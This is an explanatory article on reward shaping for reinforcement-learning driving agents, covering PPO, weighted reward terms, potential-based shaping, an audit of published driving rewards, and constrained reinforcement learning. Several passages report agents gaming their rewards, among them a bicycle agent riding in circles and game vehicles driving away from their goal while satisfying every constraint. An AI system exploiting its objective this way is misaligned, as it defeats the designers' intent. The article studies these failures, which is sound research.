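# Reward shaping for autonomous driving: hard safety limits, driving-style weights and tacit driver knowledge

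## How a driving agent learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In autonomous driving the environment is usually a simulator, because an untrained agent drives very badly. The reward comes from a reward function, which a designer writes or, more recently, trains another model to supply. Because no one instructs the agent directly, it learns to keep its distance or slow down near a school only if doing so earns more reward. Reward shaping, in the broad sense, means designing the reward so that the agent learns the behaviour the designer wants.

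### The basic terms

The state is the situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed, the lanes, the other road users and the traffic lights. The agent usually receives only part of it, as camera images or a list of nearby vehicles. An action is a control command, typically steering together with acceleration or braking. The policy is the learned rule, nowadays a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to probabilities over actions. After each action, the simulator advances by a fraction of a second, the reward function returns one number for what the agent did and what followed, and the cycle repeats until the drive ends. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use the open-source simulator CARLA. Most of the drives in those papers end at a collision, at the destination,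 or when the car strays too far from its path. Some also end when the car has stood still for too long.

The agent's target is the return, the sum of rewards over the drive. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for 37% of its full value, and one thirty seconds ahead for about 5%. The agent therefore has little reason to give way now for the sake of a clear junction half a minute later. *MILER* (2026), a project that trains in simulation for use on a real vehicle, set γ to 1 so that an agent with unlimited time to collect its reward would gain nothing from hurrying, but this made training harder.

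### From rewards to a policy

Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, name two dominant training methods, soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts the policy's parameters step by step in the direction that raises the expected return.

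First, many copies of the simulator run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record every observation, action and reward. Because the policy outputs probabilities, it behaves differently in similar situations, sometimes braking early and sometimes late.

Next comes the question of which actions deserve credit. A second network, the critic, predicts the return to expect from each state. The advantage of an action is the amount by which events turned out better than that prediction. In its simplest form it is

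A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the critic's prediction before the action and V(s′) its prediction afterwards. Early braking can therefore earn a positive advantage even though the reward at that step was poor, because the car ends up in a state with better prospects.

The algorithm then changes the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. A large change based on one batch of drives can ruin the policy, so PPO divides the new probability of each action by the old one and gives no credit for further improvement once this ratio leaves a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. If the policy braked with probability 10% in some situation and braking turned out well, PPO gives no credit in this batch for raising that probability above 12%. The algorithm discards the data after several passes and drives again. Schulman and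 colleagues tested the band on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with the band and −0.39 without it.

The designer's intentions affect this loop only through the reward. A consideration left out of the formula has no influence on the policy, and a badly sized one influences the policy according to its actual size, not its intended importance.

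### A typical driving reward

Most driving rewards are weighted sums. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the usual terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. With lane position as a term of its own, a representative version reads:

r = w₁ · progress − w₂ · collision − w₃ · jerk − w₄ · lane offset − w₅ · rule breaches

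Progress is the distance covered along the route since the last step. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend measuring it along the road, since rewarding speed alone would also reward a car for driving away from its destination. Collision is 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise. Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, is a proxy for discomfort. Lane offset is the distance from the lane centre. It mostly serves to speed up learning (a shaping reward in the narrow sense), whereas progress and collisions are part of the true objective, the outcomes the designer wants from a drive.

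The numbers in this example are invented. The weights are 0.1 per metre of progress, 50 for a collision, 0.05 per unit of jerk, 0.5 per metre of lane offset and 5 per rule breach. Each step lasts one second, far longer than in a real simulator. The table gives each term after weighting.

| Second | What happens | Progress | Collision | Jerk | Lane offset | Rule breach | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
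| 1 | Free road at 10 m/s | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Brakes behind a cyclist | +0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Passes across a solid line | +1.0 | 0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −5.1 |

With γ = 0.99, the return over the three seconds is 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.9801 × 5.1, or about −3.70. If the car had stayed behind the cyclist at 5 m/s, the third reward would have been 0.4 and the return about 1.69, so waiting gives the higher return over three seconds. Over a longer drive it may not. Each second behind the cyclist earns 0.4, compared with 0.9 on the free road, and the illegal pass earns 5.5 less than waiting in the second it happens. Passing therefore gives the higher return if the cyclist would hold the car up for more than about another twelve seconds. Tripling the penalty for rule breaches raises that threshold to a little under forty seconds, but a long enough delay still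 favours crossing the solid line.

Published rewards have the same form but more terms. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains one policy on a per-step sum of eleven named terms. The coefficients include 2.0 for reaching the goal, 3.0 each for collisions and leaving the road, 0.05 for comfort and 0.0038 for keeping to the lane centre. The small coefficients matter more than their size suggests, because a car can incur a lane penalty at every step but may collide only once. A second policy in the study has only the goal, collision and off-road terms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses four components: progress, speed, lane offset, and a final bonus or penalty for finishing, crashing or leaving the road. Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for setting such weights by hand, which is one reason some designers multiply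 or rank the terms instead of adding them.

### Three kinds of term

Some reward terms express hard limits, which are requirements that no amount of progress or comfort may outweigh. The standard examples are avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The solid line in the example was not a hard limit, because a twelve-second delay was enough to outweigh it. The designer could make it one by ending the drive the first time the car crosses the line, or by adding a filter that blocks the crossing before the car carries it out.

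Style weights are coefficients that set how much comfort, speed, spacing and lane position count within the hard safety limits. No single setting is correct, since two drivers may both be safe while one accelerates gently and the other hurries. Some designers vary the weights on purpose. For example, *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) gives simulated vehicles different weights within the same reward formula to make the traffic more realistic.

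Semantic incentives are reward terms that depend on what a scene means. A careful driver slows down for a child near the kerb but not for a litter bin in the same place, yet a reward based only on distances and speeds would be the same in both cases. Semantic incentives are the rarest kind of term, and Abouelazm and colleagues found no paper in their review that adapted its reward to the driving context.

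Real systems blur these categories. In the eleven-term sum above, a collision is just another weighted term, so only the size of its weight makes it resemble a limit. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) comes closer to a true limit. It gives a flat −5 to any 3.2-second stretch of driving that contains a collision or a departure of more than half a metre from the drivable area, whatever else happened in it. Yet the same reward multiplies progress by factors for comfort, speed, lane position and time to collision (the seconds left before impact if nobody changes course), so it groups a safety margin with matters of style. Red lights also fit more than one category. Recognising one requires reading the scene, but *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) ends the drive when the car runs one, just as it does for a crash.

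### Where designers use such rewards

The oldest use of a reward is to train a driving agent from scratch in a simulator, and the scale of this training has grown quickly. Jaeger and colleagues trained with PPO for 300 million simulated steps in CARLA, where earlier work had used one to ten million, and for 500 million in a second simulator, nuPlan. One machine with eight GPUs was enough.

In self-play, copies of the same policy control the other road users. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic improves along with the policy, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios. Its leading example is Gigaflow, a 2025 system trained entirely on synthetic maps. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) applied self-play to a map of Tartu, Estonia, with the aim of driving there, but its policies fell short of Gigaflow's results. Variety of roads seems to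 matter a great deal. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), going from 10 training maps to 10,000 cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 42.8% to 3.2% in one test setting, before the researchers added any human demonstrations. Rewards can also influence camera-driven models indirectly. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), such a model learns to imitate a Gigaflow-style policy.

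A third use of a reward is to further train a model that has already learned from recorded human driving. The model proposes several trajectories for the same scene, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *PerlAD* (2026) scores collisions, lane keeping and progress, and adds a penalty for distance from the path that the human driver took. According to the paper, a comprehensive rule-based reward was hard to write from the dataset's annotations. The penalty encourages the car to slow at stop signs even though the reward has no rule about them. *DriveReward* (2026) gets its scores from a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. Adding these scores, including one for legality, to rule-based scores made several driving models safer but slightly less efficient.

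Finally, a car can use a scoring function while it drives. The planner generates many candidate trajectories, scores each one and follows the best, as *SparseDriveV2* (2026) does. A badly chosen weight in the scoring function then distorts the choice of path directly, rather than through training.

### What the benchmarks measure

Four benchmarks recur in this literature, and their scores resemble training rewards.

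CARLA's public leaderboard sends an agent along set routes through staged hazards. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the driving score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. An agent that finishes a route but hits one pedestrian scores 50 out of 100, while an agent whose only infraction is running one red light scores 71.

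The nuPlan benchmark starts from real scenes, drawn from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities, then moves the car according to the planner's decisions. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) average the planner's scores for time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, then multiply the result by factors that fall to zero for serious failures such as leaving the road.

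*NAVSIM* (2024) applies a similar formula to a shorter test. The model receives real camera images and produces one four-second plan, and other road users do not react to it. On the selected difficult scenes, human drivers score 95%, while holding speed and direction constant scores 22%. The second version also scores traffic-light compliance, driving direction and lane keeping. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), it does not penalize the model for failing an item on which the recorded human driver also scored zero. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced this version's second stage, which uses synthetic images from positions the car might have reached after its first plan.

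Waymax (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator built on nine-second recordings from Waymo's vehicles, reports separate measures of route progress, collisions, leaving the road or the route, physically impossible motion, and distance from what the recorded vehicle did.

The resemblance between reward and benchmark makes scores harder to compare, because a high score is weaker evidence of good driving when the same formula has guided the training. *DriveReward* trains models directly on a prediction of the NAVSIM score. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports that the model with the highest NAVSIM score in its comparison was trained on data selected for high NAVSIM scores, an advantage that the paper's self-play teacher did not have.

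## Shaping rewards and the objective they are meant to serve

A driving reward usually combines the true objective with shaping rewards, which are hints about how to achieve it. The usual shaping reward is for keeping near the lane centre, which matters only as a way to arrive safely and comfortably. The agent receives only the sum, so a shaping reward counts as much as an equally large reward for the true objective.

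Designers add shaping rewards because outcomes arrive late. An untrained agent may crash on drive after drive without reaching its destination, and if it is rewarded only on arrival, it has nothing to learn from. Even when the agent does arrive, a single reward at the end does not show which of several thousand steering commands helped. A small reward for staying in lane gives feedback immediately, but the agent may pursue that reward even where it conflicts with the intended outcome.

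### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, reports an early example of a shaping reward that produced unintended behaviour. The agent had to keep a bicycle upright and then ride it to a goal. The first reward function rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

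The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the fault with a small example. Four positions lie in a row, and an agent loses 1 point for each move between them and earns 100 for the final step to the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so stepping forward and back earns 1 point. An agent with unlimited time can repeat this forever and earn more than it would by reaching the goal. The remedy is to subtract 3 points whenever the agent moves back. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything, and the agent does best by heading for the goal.

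### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back if it returns. The theorem, as Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, summarises it, is that any policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it.

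Adding up the extra rewards over a whole drive shows why. If the car passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every later potential except the last, making this a telescoping sum. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the designer sets the potential of the end state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the drive began, and the agent cannot influence that. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Klassen points out that this applies to good policies as well as the single best one. That matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

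The condition on the end state is easy to overlook. Suppose the potential rises as the car nears its destination, and the designer leaves it in place when a drive ends in a crash. A car that crashes near the destination then keeps more of the extra reward than one that crashes early, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Wiewiora's own result gives another way to understand the theorem. In Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a table of Q-values, its estimates of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that adding F to the reward at every step has the same effect on learning as leaving the reward alone and adding Φ(s) to the starting Q-values. A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which the agent corrects with experience. An ordinary bonus is never corrected this way, because it is part of the return that the agent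 is trying to estimate.

The theorem does not show that learning will be faster. Wiewiora warns that if the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The ideal potential would be the return that the best policy earns from each state, but a designer who knew that would not need to train an agent. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, found that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, although they were less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. It also notes that most successful robot learning has used direct shaping, which lacks the theorem's guarantee.

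### A lane-centre bonus and a lane-centre potential

The difference matters for the most common hint in driving. Suppose a car takes seven seconds to pass a cyclist. One designer pays a bonus of 1 point for every second on the lane centre. Another uses a potential of −0.5 per metre of distance from the centre, so that Φ is 0 on the centre line and −1 two metres away. With γ = 1 for simplicity, a car that moves over to give the cyclist room receives these amounts:

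| Second | What the car does | Bonus | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives on the centre line | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | Moves out by 2 m | 0 | −1 |
| 3 to 6 | Passes the cyclist | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Returns to the centre line | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 2 | 0 |

A car that stays on the centre line and squeezes past receives 7 points from the bonus and 0 from the potential. The bonus makes moving over 5 points worse than squeezing past, while the potential adds the same amount to both. If squeezing past carries a 5% risk of a collision, the expected loss is 2.5 points, using the penalty of 50 from the earlier worked example. An agent then does better to move over if it has the potential or no shaping reward, but better to squeeze past if it has the bonus.

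The bonus also rewards long drives, since a car stopped on the centre line collects a point every second. A penalty for lane offset avoids this but gives an off-centre car an incentive to end the drive, because that stops the penalties.

Published rewards often contain both forms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* rewards progress as a change in position along the lane, so a car cannot gain more reward by covering the same stretch twice, but it penalizes lane offset at every step. Özkaya and Gauger (2026), in *Optimal Reward Shaping*, trained an agent to park in a simulated street. One term rewards any increase in the share of the car inside the parking lane and subtracts that reward when the share falls. A second term rewards the share itself at every step, so the car also gains reward for staying there. A fixed penalty per step discourages idling.

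### The audit by Knox and colleagues

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers evidence on how often designers used shaping rewards without any guarantee. It examines the reward functions in 19 publications, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Knox and colleagues studied ten in detail and wrote to the authors to fill gaps. The reviewed papers are now old, and driving agents have improved greatly since, but no other work in this literature has examined rewards so closely.

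Thirteen of the 19 publications included shaping rewards, and two more arguably did. These rewards encouraged behaviours such as staying near the lane centre, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. One penalised having the turn signal on. Such rewards can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

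Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping reward from the true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the 1999 theorem, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these two, by Jaritz and colleagues, trained an agent to drive in a racing video game. The agent's reward was the car's speed multiplied by a factor that fell as the car moved away from the middle of the track or pointed away from the track's direction. A fast racing line cuts across the track in bends, but Jaritz and colleagues reported that "the car will always try to remain in the track center" and recognised that their reward encouraged this.

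Most of the eight papers also evaluated their trained agents by measures other than the return, such as collision rates. If an agent crashes often, a reader cannot tell whether it failed to learn the behavior the reward encouraged or learned that behavior and crashes because of it.

Knox and colleagues organised the audit around eight sanity checks, which a designer can apply to any reward function before or after training:

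| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 publications used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 rewards failed |
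| 4. Loopholes | A trained agent shows a bad habit that the reward encourages | The racing agent stayed in the track centre |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome that people care about | All 10 rewards omitted at least one |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent drives well | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
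| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, discount factor, time step or conditions for ending a drive | 9 of 10 papers |

The 2021 version treats the first four as faults and the others as warnings. The 2023 journal version also treats a missing attribute as a fault.

Knox and colleagues object to designing rewards by trial and error because they argue that a reward defines the problem. A designer who keeps changing it to suit one algorithm may end up with a reward that works only for that algorithm, on the same roads and for the same length of training. They make an exception for shaping rewards that the designer has defined separately, because those are part of the solution. Reward weights and an algorithm's settings can also interact strongly. Özkaya and Gauger had to search for both together in their parking study, because training with standard settings consistently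 failed.

### Crashing or staying parked

The second check compares an imaginary drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. Nobody would choose the crash, so a sound reward should give the parked car the higher return. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. They could not do so for the tenth because collisions were impossible in that paper's simulation.

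The reward from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator shows how this happens. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It deducted 2 points for leaving the lane completely but only 0.00002 for total damage to the car. On a 1 km route, an agent earns 1,003 points for finishing, about 501 for driving 500 metres and then crashing at 60 km/h, and 0 for staying parked. An agent that can arrive safely therefore has no incentive to crash, but one that is certain to crash still scores more by setting off than by staying parked.

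These sums ignore discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training, and they depend on assumptions about speed and route length. Knox and colleagues expected other reasonable assumptions to give the same qualitative result. That seems right for the CARLA reward, where the gap is 501 points to 0.

Time limits can also affect the result. One of the two rewards that passed, by Isele and colleagues, was for crossing intersections. It subtracted 0.01 points for every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision. A car that stays put until the 20-second limit loses only 1 point. Without the limit, a car that had to wait longer than 200 seconds would lose more by waiting than by crashing at once.

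### The indifference point

Passing that test shows only that a certain crash is worse than not driving. The third check asks how likely a crash must be before staying parked becomes the better choice. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with all other trips ending in a crash halfway. At the indifference point, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

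Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 100 points for a collision. On a 10 km trip, a car earns 10 points if it succeeds, 5 − 100 = −95 if it crashes halfway, and 0 if it stays parked. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10p − 95(1 − p) = 0, so p = 95/105, or about 90.5%. That is 9.5 successful trips for every crash, or 95 km of successful trips plus 5 km before the crash. Under this reward, driving therefore scores higher than staying parked whenever the car crashes less than once per 100 km.

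The trip length cancels out, so for a reward of this form, driving breaks even when the distance per crash equals the collision penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer can therefore calculate the risk tolerance from the weights. The worked example in the previous section gave 0.1 points per metre and deducted 50 per collision. Leaving its other terms aside, driving breaks even at one crash every 500 metres, even though the weights look cautious.

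The published rewards were lenient on crashes too. For the intersection reward, Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 0.8 for a success, −1 for staying put and −10.1 for a crash. Crossing and staying put therefore have equal expected return at a success rate of p = 83.5%, or about five successes per crash. Since each crossing is about 20 metres long, the indifference point is one crash per 0.11 km. For the other reward that passed the parking test, which was for driving through crowds, it is one crash per 1.02 km.

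For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often American drivers have collisions. Drivers aged 16 and 17 have the most collisions per kilometre, and a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more multiplies the risk by about 37. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would make driving worthwhile for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver of that age.

The comparison is rough because the human figures include only collisions reported to the police, and a kilometre of busy intersections is more dangerous than a kilometre of ordinary road. Both differences make the gap look wider than it is. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the racing-game reward should not be held to this standard. The indifference point also doesn't predict how often a trained agent will crash, because an agent that can avoid collisions without losing progress earns more reward by doing so,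 whatever the size of the penalty. The indifference point matters when driving cautiously slows progress, such as when a car has to wait for a gap in traffic.

Raising the penalty can stop the agent from learning to drive. Early in training, almost every attempt to drive ends in a crash, so under a heavy penalty the agent learns to stay where it is. Özkaya and Gauger call the result a "cautious coward", a car that freezes or stays well away from the parking space. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. The low penalty is then a temporary form of shaping, and the final policy is trained on the true objective.

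### Outcomes or methods

Knox and colleagues summarise their advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning give the same advice. One reason is that people are often wrong about the best method, as the racing agent shows. The more general reason is that shaping can lead the agent to make bad trade-offs. If fuel cost and collisions both belong to the true objective and are weighted correctly, an agent that burns extra fuel to avoid a crash has made a good trade. But an agent that sacrifices some safety to stay closer to the lane centre has given up something people want for something they don't. Because shaping makes the agent learn faster, the designer may never notice if it has also lowered the agent's best possible performance.

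The main reply is that outcomes are too rare to learn from. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) tested this in CARLA on lane-following routes without other traffic. One agent received 1 point for reaching the goal without a collision and nothing otherwise. It succeeded in 1.2% of attempts on routes it had not seen in training. A second agent, whose reward included terms for lane offset, heading, speed and progress, succeeded in 40.3%.

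The results for the first two agents favour shaping. Khanzada and Kwon then gave a third agent only the reward for success, but trained its world model to match the second agent's. A world model is a network that predicts how the scene will change and lets the agent practise on its predictions. The third agent did not copy the second agent's actions or its estimates of future reward. It succeeded in 49.5% of attempts and stayed slightly closer to the lane centre than the second agent, at an average of 0.74 metres compared with 0.82, although its reward contained no lane term.

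Another agent was rewarded only for success and trained with hindsight experience replay. This method treats a place the agent reached as if it had been the goal, so failed drives also provide successes to learn from. The agent succeeded in 45.5% of attempts on the unseen routes, but it had 16.9 collisions per kilometre, compared with 10.0 for the agent with the detailed reward.

Overtaking was harder. The agent with the detailed reward succeeded in 95% of attempts on its training routes but only 0.2% on new ones. The agent with the borrowed world model succeeded in 93% and 6%, and the one using hindsight replay almost never did. These are small experiments, with three training runs per method and collision rates far too high for a real road. They partly support the reply, because rare outcomes alone were not enough for these agents. They also suggest that hints can help an agent learn how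 traffic moves even when the reward for its final policy leaves them out. Much longer training may also reduce the need for hints, as *CaRL* suggests with its simple reward for completing the route.

To reward outcomes, designers must also be able to define them. Even progress is hard to define. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both make the same average progress, but most passengers would much prefer the second. Obeying the law is even harder to define, because fines, court time and prison have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. Governments already do this for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020.

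### What later reviews found

Reviews since the audit describe many of the same habits. Abouelazm and colleagues found no standard definition of safety that a designer could build into a reward. Many papers used a hand-set collision penalty that was the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine papers left out comfort. They call for a framework for validating rewards, which is close to what the eight checks were meant to start.

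Lane-centre terms remain popular. In their review of about 100 papers, Delavari and colleagues list 38 that penalise distance from the lane centre or planned path and only four that penalise jerk. They classify the lane-centre penalty as a safety term, so the distinction between a hint and an outcome has not become standard.

Reporting has improved somewhat. More than 50 of the papers in that review give the average reward or return of their trained agents, whereas only three of the eight papers in the audit that used reward shaping did. However, Knox and colleagues had asked for separate figures for the true and shaped returns, and an average under the training reward combines the two.

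In 2026, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* still listed undesired risk tolerance and preference orders that conflict with human judgement among the current problems of reward design, citing the review by Abouelazm and colleagues as confirmation. But that review relies on the analysis by Knox and colleagues for the choice between crashing and waiting, so it is not independent evidence that newer rewards have the same fault.

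## Hard safety limits

A hard limit must hold no matter how much progress or comfort the car would gain by breaking it, so a large penalty cannot create one. As the indifference point showed, any finite penalty leaves some crash rate at which driving still yields a net reward. Making the collision penalty in the first worked example 100 times larger moves the break-even point from one crash every 500 metres to one every 50 kilometres, but does not remove it.

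Any car on a public road has some chance of crashing, so with an infinite crash penalty, every policy that drives would have a return of minus infinity, and a careful policy would score no better than a reckless one. Very large finite penalties can also cause problems. According to *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter in the collection *Autonomes Fahren*, a controller may produce rapidly changing commands or extreme actions when some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others. Kamran (2024), in *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty*, observes that penalties for risky situations usually lead either to a few failures on the road or to an overly cautious policy.

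Designers can place a hard safety limit outside the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning applies the limit during training, and a run-time filter applies it while the car drives.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

Here the agent receives two numbers after each action, a reward and a cost. The cost counts something the designer wants to limit, such as each second spent too close to the car ahead. The designer also sets a budget d, and training looks for the policy π that solves

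maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return and J_C is the expected total cost of a drive.

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost budget of 8. Suppose the first is a fast driver, with a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second a careful one, with a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the fast policy because its return is higher, while constrained reinforcement learning selects the careful one because the fast policy exceeds the budget.

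The usual algorithm folds the budget into a single objective, the Lagrangian, by means of an adjustable weight λ called the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of drives and record the rewards and costs.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary method such as PPO, using r − λc as the reward at each step, where r is the original reward and c the cost.
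3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size and J_C is now the average cost measured in the batch.

The multiplier λ rises when the agent is over budget, so the cost counts for more in the next round, and falls when the agent is under budget, so the agent can pursue reward more freely. It stops at zero because a negative value would reward the agent for incurring costs.

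Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.2, and the agent can choose only between the two policies in the exercise. The fast policy is 4 over budget, so λ rises by 0.8 per round and reaches 3.2 after four rounds. The fast policy is now worth 90 − 3.2 × 12 = 51.6 and the careful one 70 − 3.2 × 5 = 54, so the agent switches. The careful policy is 3 under budget, which lowers λ to 2.6, and the agent switches back. The multiplier then hovers around 2.86, the weight at which the two policies are equally good. A designer who guessed a fixed weight of 2 would get the fast policy and exceed the budget.

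### Are thresholds easier to set than weights?

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) show in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* how hard it can be to enforce several rules at once with penalties. In their work at the games company Ubisoft, an agent had to reach a goal in a video-game arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first tried to enforce these rules with penalties, testing seven values for each weight. With the marker rule alone, many of the weights worked. With the marker and lava rules together, only 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both and still did well at the main task, and with all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

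Roy and colleagues scored each unwanted behaviour 1 whenever it occurred and 0 otherwise. The limit is then a share of time, such as "in lava for at most 1% of steps", which a designer can choose without knowing the scale of the main reward. The comparison is somewhat biased against penalties, since a finer search might have found more good weights, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge can make the search easier. But each new rule still multiplies the number of weight combinations by seven.

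In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, Brodeur describes an internship project that applied the method to vehicles in a game. Brodeur had seen a reward function at Ubisoft that took almost 400 lines of code, and the project replaced such formulas with a few yes-or-no constraints. Setting the thresholds still took thought, because no vehicle can hold an exact target speed. A constraint requiring one would always fail, and its weight would keep growing. Brodeur split it into "too fast" and "too slow" and allowed each for a share of the time. The two shares had to add up to at least 100%, because the vehicle is always one or the other.

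A few hours into training, the vehicles turned round and drove away from their destination at the target speed. This met every constraint, because the rule for staying on the path measured only sideways distance from it. Brodeur added a constraint requiring progress along the path, and the vehicles learned to follow it after about 20 hours of training. Thresholds removed the need to guess weights, but the designer still had to think of every requirement.

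For road traffic, the closest comparison is *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics* (Kamran, Simão and colleagues, 2022), a study of cars merging into traffic. The study showed that a reward designed for safety and efficiency in one kind of traffic might not give the best behaviour when other drivers became more or less willing to make room. Constrained algorithms with a simple reward and cost remained safe and efficient without retuning the reward. A likely reason is that a weight sets how heavily risk is penalised, so the amount of risk the agent takes still depends on the traffic, whereas a constraint limits that amount directly.

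In *CRLLK*, Gao, Singh and colleagues applied the same idea to lane keeping, where designers often retune the weights for each scenario. Their method learned the weights along with the policy, was more efficient and reliable than ordinary reinforcement learning, and worked in demonstrations on a real vehicle.

### An average does not protect each drive

The budget applies to the expected cost, so an agent can offset a dangerous drive with several safer ones. In the textbook example, an agent that used the fast policy on three drives out of seven and the careful policy on the other four would have an average cost of exactly 8. Its average return would be 78.6, compared with 70 for always driving carefully. The constrained method therefore ranks this agent higher, even though it exceeds the budget on three drives out of seven. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under such constraints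 may have to be random.

A budget of one crash per thousand drives would let an agent crash at a certain junction every time, if only one drive in a thousand went through it. Setting the budget to zero does not solve this. Costs are never negative, so the penalty weight λ could then only rise, and the agent would end up with the very large penalty that the method was meant to avoid.

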